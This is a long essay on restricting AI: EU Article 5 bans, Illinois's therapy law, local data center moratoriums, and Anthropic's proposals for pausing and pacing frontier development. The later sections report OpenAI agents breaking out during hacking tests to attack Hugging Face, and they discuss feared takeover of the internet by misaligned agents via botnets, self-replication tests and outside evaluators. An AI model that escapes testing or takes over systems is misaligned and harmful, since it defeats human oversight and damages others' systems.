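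The column recommends the Amish approach to technology. The Amish are a religious group in the United States known for doing without cars and household electricity. Their elders discuss how a new technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and then they experiment. Many Amish use telephones but keep them in sheds, away from the home. When mobile phones arrived, some communities allowed them only in buggies. An AI-free space similarly allows a technology in general but excludes it from the places where it would do the most damage. But Amish elders have an authority over their members that no university or city council has, and their communities largely agree about what to protect.

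There is some evidence that skills fade when people rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in about 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the clinics adopted it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

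Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved many more practice problems, but when they later worked alone, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These results are a good reason to make learners do some work unaided. They also support building better tutoring software, so they don't justify keeping every kind of AI out of schools.

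### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Limits on use are easier to put in place than a general halt, which would need the United States and China to agree and to accept inspections of their chips. A judge could ban chatbots from a courtroom immediately, and schools, licensing boards and product regulators already enforce similar rules.

The largest set of such limits is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain practices throughout the EU. Eight have been unlawful since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide. They include social scoring, subliminal manipulation, and building databases of faces by indiscriminately scraping images. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

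The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to creating an AI-free space. It covers workplaces, schools and universities. Nobody may sell or use a system there to "infer emotions of a natural person", in the words of the legal text reproduced in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager may still look at a worker's face and conclude that the worker is miserable. (Legislators also doubted that the software was reliable, so they were not relying only on the idea that such judgments belong to people.)

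Other prohibitions are narrower than their names suggest. The ban on predicting crime applies to software that assesses people solely by profiling them or evaluating their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The examples of forbidden systems in *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include software that predicts riots or terrorism from people's facial features without any such human assessment. The rule resembles Pele's right to a human decision because software may help but a person must make the judgment.

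In 2026 the EU added two more prohibitions through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators adopted it on July 8 (Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), and the prohibitions have applied since December 2 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). One covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems, including "nudifier" apps, that make or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

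The political agreement that legislators reached in May covers apps built to make such images, as well as anyone who puts a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* states that the ban therefore extends to providers of general-purpose AI. A ban on one use can thus require the company that built a model to change it before selling it.

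Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act protect victims. An intimate image made without consent would be just as wrong if someone had painted it by hand, so the new prohibitions don't depend on the idea that certain activities need a human participant. Article 5 is therefore good evidence that a legislature can ban particular uses of AI across the EU, but weaker evidence that it would do so to protect independent thought or human company. The bans' effect is also hard to measure, because an employer who decides against buying emotion-reading software leaves no record of the decision.

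### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois has gone further and reserved therapy for people. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the patient's consent before using it on a recording or transcript of a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with patients, make therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional regulator can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

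Enforcement is fairly simple because the state already licenses therapists and investigates complaints about people who practice without a license. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an AI therapy app, had blocked users in Illinois in response to the law, while some other companies had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity.

The Illinois law is much less effective against general chatbots. People tell ChatGPT about their marriages and panic attacks, although OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. So patients who pay for therapy in the state can expect a human therapist, but the law doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot instead. The ban could push people from an app designed for mental health to a general one with fewer relevant safeguards. How well the law works depends partly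 on whether this has happened, and a count of blocked apps doesn't measure that.

### Children and AI companions

California considered keeping children away from AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, but decided mostly to regulate the chatbots instead. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation, among other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors.

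Newsom signed a milder law, SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

These rules address how a companion might be dangerous. They do almost nothing for a parent who objects to a child's closest friend being a product. Character.AI, which makes one of the best-known companion apps and was facing lawsuits from bereaved families, went further than the state in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

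Any age-based exclusion requires companies to find out which users are children. Children can lie when asked their age, and more reliable checks mean collecting documents or face scans from adults too. Enforcing an AI-free childhood at home while protecting privacy is therefore harder than enforcing an AI-free classroom.

### A school that bans AI

Suppose a secondary school bans students from using AI in lessons and exams. Its students do homework on their own computers, its teachers mark essays with software, and local employers expect new staff to use AI every day.

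The ban works well in the classroom. Teachers can see what is on students' desks and ask for handwritten work. Students regularly practise starting from a blank page. Those who refuse AI don't fall behind, because their classmates don't have it either, so Pele's second article, the promise that opting out will carry no penalty, holds during the lesson. Exam results also show what a student can do alone, which matters to anyone who relies on those results.

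The school has much less control over homework. A student who spends 30 hours a week in lessons is awake for about 80 more, when teachers can't see what they do. Software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some students' own work. The school can count only work done in class. This protects the marks, but it takes up lesson time, and students who let a chatbot do their homework still miss the practice.

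The school could, however, stop using its marking software at any time. Its rule applies only to students, so software may still grade the essays they have to write without AI. EU law would allow this. The compliance guide *Risk Classification* lists grading software as high-risk under the AI Act, which means it is legal but subject to extra duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties until December 2, 2027, according to Paul, Weiss. A European school may use AI to grade an essay but not to read the writer's mood. If the school believes that students deserve a human reader, it can extend its ban to staff, who would then have to spend many hours marking.

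The school has no control over employers. Some will value a graduate who can write and reason without help, others will prefer one who has used AI for years, and some will screen applications with AI. The school could teach students to use AI in one course and keep it out of the others, much as the Amish keep the telephone in a shed. That seems better than total exclusion, since it protects the practice students need while accepting that they will use the tools eventually. But the school cannot guarantee that years of working unaided won't put its students at a disadvantage.

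### Bloomington's ordinance against superintelligence

The city council in Bloomington, Indiana, tried to ban a kind of AI from the entire town, though for the reasons a safety advocate would give. Council member Dave Rollo sponsored an ordinance that would prohibit distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within city limits. Sandweiss (2026) explains in *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that the term meant technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" on measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. Nobody has built such a system, so the ordinance would not have immediately affected any AI in use.

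Bloomington's ordinance banning artificial superintelligence followed a council resolution in June 2026 that told city officials to study the existential risks of AI. Supporters presented the ordinance as a temporary measure to fill the gap left by state and federal law, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor.

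The council amended the text, partly to reassure ordinary users of AI, and passed it 7–0 on November 4 with two members absent. On November 19 Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would not sign it, which counts as a veto under Indiana law. The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes, no earlier than its December 2 meeting. Rollo said he still hoped to work with her on a version she could sign (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*).

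Thomson took the risks of autonomous AI seriously, but she feared that the ordinance would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city. Rollo had tried to answer this concern the night before, telling the council that the banned technology was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here" or at Indiana University, whose approach to AI he praised. His definition supports that claim for now, but it would reassure companies less as their products improved, because the city had no established way to tell when a model fell under the ban.

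Her objection about enforcement is stronger. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said in the statement printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026). She asked how the city would identify violations and was especially troubled that it might have to monitor private digital activity. The city could avoid some of this by acting only against companies that openly offered superintelligence to local customers. But a resident could use a model running in another state over the internet, and the city couldn't detect that without monitoring.

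Even perfect enforcement of its ordinance would not have made Bloomington safe, because a superintelligence that escaped human control in California would threaten the city about as much as one running in its city hall. By contrast, a parent who wants a classroom without AI gets most of the benefit once that classroom is free of it, whatever the neighboring school does. The ordinance could reduce the risk of catastrophe only by persuading other governments to act, and local leaders did hope that other cities and higher legislative bodies would follow. It should therefore be seen as an appeal to other governments, even though it carries penalties, and the mockery it attracted does not matter if it leads other places to adopt effective rules.

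The same council had passed a more practical ban in October, on automated license plate readers (Indiana Daily Student, *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology*, 2026). Officials can find and take down a roadside camera because it is a physical object. The same is true of a data center, which also needs land, a building permit and a lot of electricity before it can open.

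## The case for stopping data centers

A company can usually train a model in a data center it already owns without asking anyone's permission, but to build a new one it needs land, a permit and electricity, and often new zoning and a large supply of water. It usually wants a tax break too. A town or county can refuse some of these. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide from a research group critical of the big AI companies, describes about a dozen local measures, including bans, temporary pauses, and rules on noise, water, energy use and subsidies.

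Data centers are also visible to the public, unlike model training. People who live near one can see hundreds of acres of construction, hear the cooling equipment and read their electricity bills. *Pause before you leap* (2026), an article in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, describes opposition to data centers as the "face of resistance" to AI and reports protests over water and power in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam. Marion Meyers, an AI researcher who helped publish a global list of groups resisting the big AI companies, says in the article that data centers are only part of the problem. Some people at a zoning hearing are worried about their wells, and others about their jobs or superintelligence, but all of them may have no other place to get a say.

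Developers have increased opposition to data centers by being secretive. Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, told Mother Jones (2026) that developers arrive under code names and insist on non-disclosure agreements, which makes people ask what they are hiding. Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, says companies count on getting approval before a community can assess the risks. This makes a data center moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction, appealing. Local Progress' *Data Centers Local Powers* (2026) recommends a moratorium of at least a year, during which officials can find out what state law allows and rewrite their own rules.

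### Electricity and water

The largest data center in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts. According to *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article in Resilience by the environmental writer Kirsten Stade, some now draw as much as 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced plans for one that would draw about 10 gigawatts. At the same rate, that would be enough for about 8 million homes.

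A utility that expects this much new demand builds power plants and lines to meet it, and may spread the cost over all its customers. *No Free Ride*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, warns that households could end up paying for underused equipment if the demand never comes. The other main complaint is water use. A 100-megawatt data center could use roughly 2 million liters a day, according to an International Energy Agency figure in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. At that rate, a 2-gigawatt center would use 40 million liters a day, though consumption depends heavily on the cooling system and the climate.

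These are good reasons to impose conditions on data centers, but weaker reasons to stop them. If a developer paid for its own grid connection and recycled its water, most of these objections would disappear. Third Way wants large users to pay for all the capacity they reserve, with penalties if they abandon a project. Congress seems to prefer this approach. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

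A halt is easier to defend where water is too scarce for a data center to use, whatever it pays, or where the extra electricity would come from burning gas for decades. A temporary halt also makes sense for a county that has no rules yet when a developer already wants to build there.

### Could local refusals slow AI everywhere?

One county's refusal to allow data centers is a targeted restriction that leaves companies free to build elsewhere and train whatever models they like. But every frontier model needs a data center, so if enough places refused, computing power would grow more slowly for everyone. *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, calls data centers the "physical backbone" of AI and says that ballot restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity.

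However, a developer needs approval in only one place. If 95 of 100 suitable counties refuse, the other five may still have room for several enormous sites. Local refusals would therefore mostly delay developers and raise their costs until nearly every place with enough power refused.

*Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has put a statewide moratorium on data centers in place. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium because it made no exception for one data center that already had approval, but said she would otherwise have signed it. In Europe, campaigners organized protests for November 6 and 7 to demand a moratorium across the continent, according to *Stop Dirty Data Centres* (Godfrey, 2026).

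States can also overrule local governments. According to The Regulatory Review, some states now require them to process permits faster and limit their grounds for refusal. Fitzgerald (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to pass one.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of the share of planned capacity that local refusals have affected. The nearest figure, from AI Policy Bulletin (2026), is that opponents in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The law professor Aziz Huq, in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), cites an estimate that American AI investment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $320 billion in an average quarter.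 The blocked and delayed projects would equal about 40 percent of that quarterly amount. This percentage greatly overstates the effect if many of the projects open a few months late or move to another county. It also compares one quarter's investment with the full price of the projects, which for a large project covers several years of spending.

Even a complete stop to construction would not stop AI development. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and could switch chips from serving customers to training. Algorithms would also keep improving, so the same number of chips would still support steadily stronger models. A construction ban is therefore an imprecise form of pacing, since it may also stop data centers intended for other uses, such as storing hospital records or streaming films.

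### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders proposed a national ban on building data centers almost six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", so they meant it to do more than protect rivers and electricity bills. The bill's findings quote the 2023 pause letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and several executives' predictions about jobs.

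The bill would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The second test would include a building with equipment typical of AI even if the owner claimed another use for it. Twenty megawatts is a hundredth of what the largest data centers can now draw.

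No one could begin or continue to build or upgrade such a site, so the ban would stop projects that are already half finished. Existing centers could keep running, though their owners presumably couldn't replace old chips with faster ones. The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that:

1. require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
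2. prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth that AI companies generate with the public;
3. ensure that new data centers don't raise anyone's electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that the communities they affect can reject them;
4. expressly end the moratorium.

The moratorium is meant to give companies that badly want to build a reason to lobby for regulation they might otherwise oppose. But the conditions for lifting it are so broad that it could last indefinitely. Economists don't know how to guarantee that a new technology will displace nobody, and almost any large building does some harm to the environment. A later Congress could, however, repeal the moratorium even if none of the conditions had been met.

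The bill is also a poor response to the fear of losing control of AI. Its only safety condition applies to products before release, so it might not cover a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Nothing in the bill stops a company from training a dangerous model in an existing data center.

The bill does more than a county can to limit development abroad. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Since hardly any country has such laws, the ban would at first cover most countries. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms.

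The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS. As of April 21, it had no Senate cosponsors and had not moved past the Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026).

### The Limits to AI Act

Stade wants to go beyond a moratorium. She wrote her November article for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which argues that an economy cannot keep growing on a finite planet. The center has drafted a Limits to AI Act, which she says "puts meaningful bounds" on the threats AI poses to people and nature. She discusses rogue AI agents and the risk of extinction as well as energy, water, noise and air pollution.

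A moratorium might not satisfy the center. S. 4214 would let construction resume once Congress had passed the required laws, but someone who thinks the economy is already too large would want a lasting limit on how much gets built. They would object even to a data center with union workers and no effect on local bills, because it would add to the total demand for energy and materials. This argument depends on the center's view of growth, which most economists reject.

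The Limits to AI Act appears to be a model bill that no member of Congress has yet introduced. Stade writes that Sanders has introduced his moratorium bill and links to its text on Congress's website, but for the Limits to AI Act she links only to the center's own page. The Act is also missing from the list of AI bills in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026), though this is weak evidence because the list also omits S. 4214.

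### What voters decided in 2026

Voters favored limiting data centers in 46 of the 47 local votes held in 2026 through election day, November 3. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed five such votes for the whole year. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 contests on November 3 and in all six earlier ones. Huq mistakenly attributes the year's total to "last week's election," writing that voters rejected new data center construction in 46 of 47 local referenda across some thirteen states. The November 3 contests took place in ten states, so about thirteen for the full year is plausible.

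"Rejected new construction" is too simple, because the questions varied widely. This is how the 41 contests on November 3 divide, using Bonatesta's descriptions:

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| A partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, a requirement for voter approval, or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
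| A non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| A non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, a new permitted use of land, or terms for negotiating with a developer | 6 | Defeated |
| A review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Defeated |

About half the measures banned or paused some construction, and nine had no legal force. The review requirement, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only contest in which voters did not favor limits. Some measures would cover data centers only indirectly. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In an earlier contest in Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require voter approval of large tax-incentive districts.

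Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 contests. Campaigners there had also tried to get a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts onto the state ballot, which required 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quotes Lindsey Short, one of the association's directors, who opposed turning away investment but conceded that "frustration like this does not come out of nowhere".

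The towns behind the result of 46 out of 47 are not a random sample, because a vote usually happens where a developer has proposed a data center or residents have organized against one. Officials and judges also kept some disputes off the ballot. A court in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives, and the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, threw out about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

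Polls are better evidence about the country as a whole, and they also show strong opposition. Huq cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which only one in nine Americans supported building AI data centers in their communities. Seven in ten oppose having one in their community, according to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026). But both figures are about the respondent's own community, and many people who object to living near an airport or prison still want airports and prisons to exist. Neither figure shows how many Americans would support a national moratorium or a halt to AI development.

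### Huq's case for going beyond the local

Huq shares the voters' anger but thinks local refusal is too narrow. Residents complain about water, the grid and noise. He sees these problems as side effects of a single business strategy. A few companies are borrowing heavily to build computing power, and they can repay the debt only by selling AI on an enormous scale. He thinks this leads to one of two bad outcomes.

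If the strategy works, AI replaces white-collar workers and income moves from wages to profits. Most democracies tax profits more lightly than wages, so governments would have less money just when more people needed help. If the strategy fails, the companies' debts could set off a financial crisis and a public bailout like the one in 2008. (Huq puts the debt at more than $500 million but presumably means billion, since the article he links to describes a "half-trillion-dollar" gamble.) A town that keeps out one data center doesn't prevent either harm.

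He may be too quick to dismiss a better result, in which AI makes workers more productive and the gains spread. He calls large productivity growth unlikely, citing a 2024 article by the economist Daron Acemoglu that predates most of what current models can do. But his point about local refusal doesn't depend on this forecast. Even if only some white-collar workers lose their jobs, most will live far from any data center, and no zoning board can compensate them.

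Defenders of local action can reply that it is available now. Huq himself thinks federal action is blocked for now and wants states and towns to prepare the way for national rules, partly by making companies bear the social costs of their data centers. Local opposition can also lead people to broader demands. David Kyler, who runs an environmental group on the Georgia coast, has campaigned against data centers because of their effects on nature and public health. By November 2026 he was arguing that only an international agreement could protect the public and supporting a petition for a global treaty to halt the advancement of AI.

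Others doubt that a moratorium is the right tool at any level of government. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable. A county could block every data center within its borders while its police department bought an untested AI system.

### Jobs, taxes and relocation

The industry says that refusals cost communities money. Mother Jones reported in April that data center construction accounted for about 3 percent of American economic growth over the previous year. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobbying group, has warned several states that they will lose investors and that developers will move to more lenient states, according to Boondoggle's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, a newsletter article sympathetic to moratoriums. Missouri state senator Mike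 Cierpiot said a moratorium would cost school districts revenue. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that data centers already must comply with federal environmental laws and many state rules, so a blanket ban would hurt the communities it is meant to protect.

The argument about jobs divides workers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes how construction unions gain from the building boom while many white-collar workers fear the AI that the finished data centers will run. Local Progress, an advocacy group, replies that the promised benefits "rarely materialize". This is a generalization, but it is plausible for permanent jobs, since a data center needs far more people to build it than to run it. S. 4214 would require quarterly reports that count temporary and permanent jobs separately at each site, and these would help settle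 the question even without a moratorium.

The Regulatory Review reports that some researchers argue states give developers more in tax incentives than the data centers bring in. Where this is true, the simplest remedy is to end the incentives. A state could then see which developers still wanted to come, and a town that had negotiated good terms might reasonably welcome a data center.

Opponents of moratoriums also warn that the United States would lose ground to China. Boondoggle answers that the country already has ten times as many data centers as Britain or Germany, which have the next most. This reply is weak because it counts a small server building the same as a 2-gigawatt campus, and because the American lead would shrink if the United States stopped building for years while China kept building.

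A developer's threat to relocate matters more to some opponents than to others. If a town refuses a data center because of its noise and water use, the refusal works even if the developer builds 300 miles away. The town's electricity bills may still rise if both places share a grid, which is one reason the AI Now Institute recommends state or regional moratoriums. But for someone who objects to what companies would train in the data center, the refusal achieves almost nothing beyond a delay.

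## The case for slowing frontier AI without stopping it

Pacing would slow AI directly, by letting capabilities advance only as fast as safeguards do, while a ban on new data centers would slow it only as a side effect. People who favor pacing agree with advocates of a halt about much of the danger, because they also think developers are making models more capable faster than they are learning to control them. But they expect that a complete stop would be impossible to arrange or would give up too much.

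Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His position depends mostly on this belief. Pacing makes most sense to someone who thinks a few extra years could solve the problem. If nobody can learn to control superintelligence in the time available, slowing down only postpones the disaster, and if developers already know how, they have little reason to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

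### Conditional pauses

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, while other safety advocates preferred a conditional one. A developer might, for example, test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. If the model completed 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability, the developer would have to pause until it could show that the danger would not arise. Alaga and Schuett applied the idea to several companies at once in *Coordinated pausing*.

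A conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up work they are already doing. It would also come later than an immediate pause, so researchers would spend it studying models closer to the dangerous ones. Even people who doubt that a very dangerous system is coming can agree that nobody should build one.

Such if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to meet this need. Testing a capable model can also cause the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was testing how well they could hack.

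Companies adopted the idea of a conditional pause anyway. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The company describes the policy as the first of its kind. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. By June 2026, however, Anthropic had retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). Anthropic, whose competitors had continued development, blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favor national competitiveness over precaution.

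### Anthropic's June statement

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic proposed a different kind of condition that depended on its competitors' behavior as well as its own tests. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for an option to pause. Clark told CNN that it was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

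Anthropic's own commitment was cautious. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026), a blog post that welcomed the statement, quotes Anthropic as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for verifying a slowdown and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a conditional prediction about its own behavior. It firmly promised only to research verification, organize discussions with governments and other companies, and publish the results.

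The urgency came from *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet and might never happen, but it gave figures to show how much of the work AI could already do. In one regular test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's best model in May 2025 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

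Choosing what to work on was still mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong choice and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for a model five months older. These figures show rapid improvement, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

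Anthropic did not pause on its own, because it thought that would only change which company led. It also admitted that verification would be difficult, writing in a passage quoted by Quartz that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process.

The Internet Governance Project thinks Anthropic's work on verification addresses the wrong obstacle. The project once campaigned for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but could not get rival states to commit to it. Better verification won't persuade a government that is determined to win the race no matter what. But some governments refuse to commit partly because they can't check what others are doing, and verification research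 could make them more willing.

### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September, arguing that the slowdown should begin immediately. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

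He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because he doesn't see what developers would have done with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he expects even an extra year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly.

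This argument is more convincing about laboratory research than about politics. A pause in 2023 could have given governments time to write laws, train inspectors and work out how to verify an agreement, none of which requires a capable model. The 2023 letter asked for some of this work. Amodei himself lists time for public deliberation as one benefit of slowing down now. Much of the work remains undone, and inspectors would now have many more chips to track.

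His argument could also justify delaying a slowdown indefinitely. Next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's, so a company could always claim that the best time to slow down is still ahead. But waiting too long is dangerous, because researchers need models capable enough to reveal the problems but too weak to cause a catastrophe. If Amodei's forecast about botnets is right, the period when frontier models fit that description could end in 2027, which is a good reason to prolong it.

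### The September plan

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

That step is to admit *embedded evaluators*. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models were aligned. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could cover research models that the developer never meant to release. By contrast, the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack arrived only after it had happened.

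The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can trust reports that its competitors are slowing down too. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar arrangements across the industry.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers and still don't always act in time. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Amodei lists the evaluators' duties as verifying, reporting and assessing. They could embarrass a company into changing course, but these duties wouldn't let them stop a training run. Until a law requires their presence, a company can presumably also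 ask them to leave.

The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination is legally difficult and will need government support, because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree to.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable. The November sequel says Washington should seek China's cooperation while keeping export controls on chips. The September essay also says that the United States can pace development without losing its lead. Chinese leaders may see little benefit in an agreement that slows everyone down while China is behind and leaves it unable to buy the chips it needs to catch up.

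### Five principles for a law

Amodei's sequel, published on November 30, outlines legislation that would turn much of this into legal duties. Its five principles are:

1. risk assessments by developers;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier as a whole.

The first principle has a precedent in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risks. The fourth and fifth would go much further by restricting how quickly a company could improve its products, even if nothing had gone wrong.

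Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, which he hopes to formalize over time. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives the main figures, some of them from Reuters. The table separates what Anthropic has undertaken from what Amodei asks of others in the two essays.

| Measure | What Anthropic has undertaken | What Amodei asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, testing and auditing | Publishes risk reports, with redactions | A law covering frontier developers |
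| Embedded evaluators | Committed in September; had begun work with them by November | Governments should require them at other frontier companies |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Common limits for companies in democracies, with government support |
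| Global coordination | Research on verification, promised in June | Negotiations between the United States and China |

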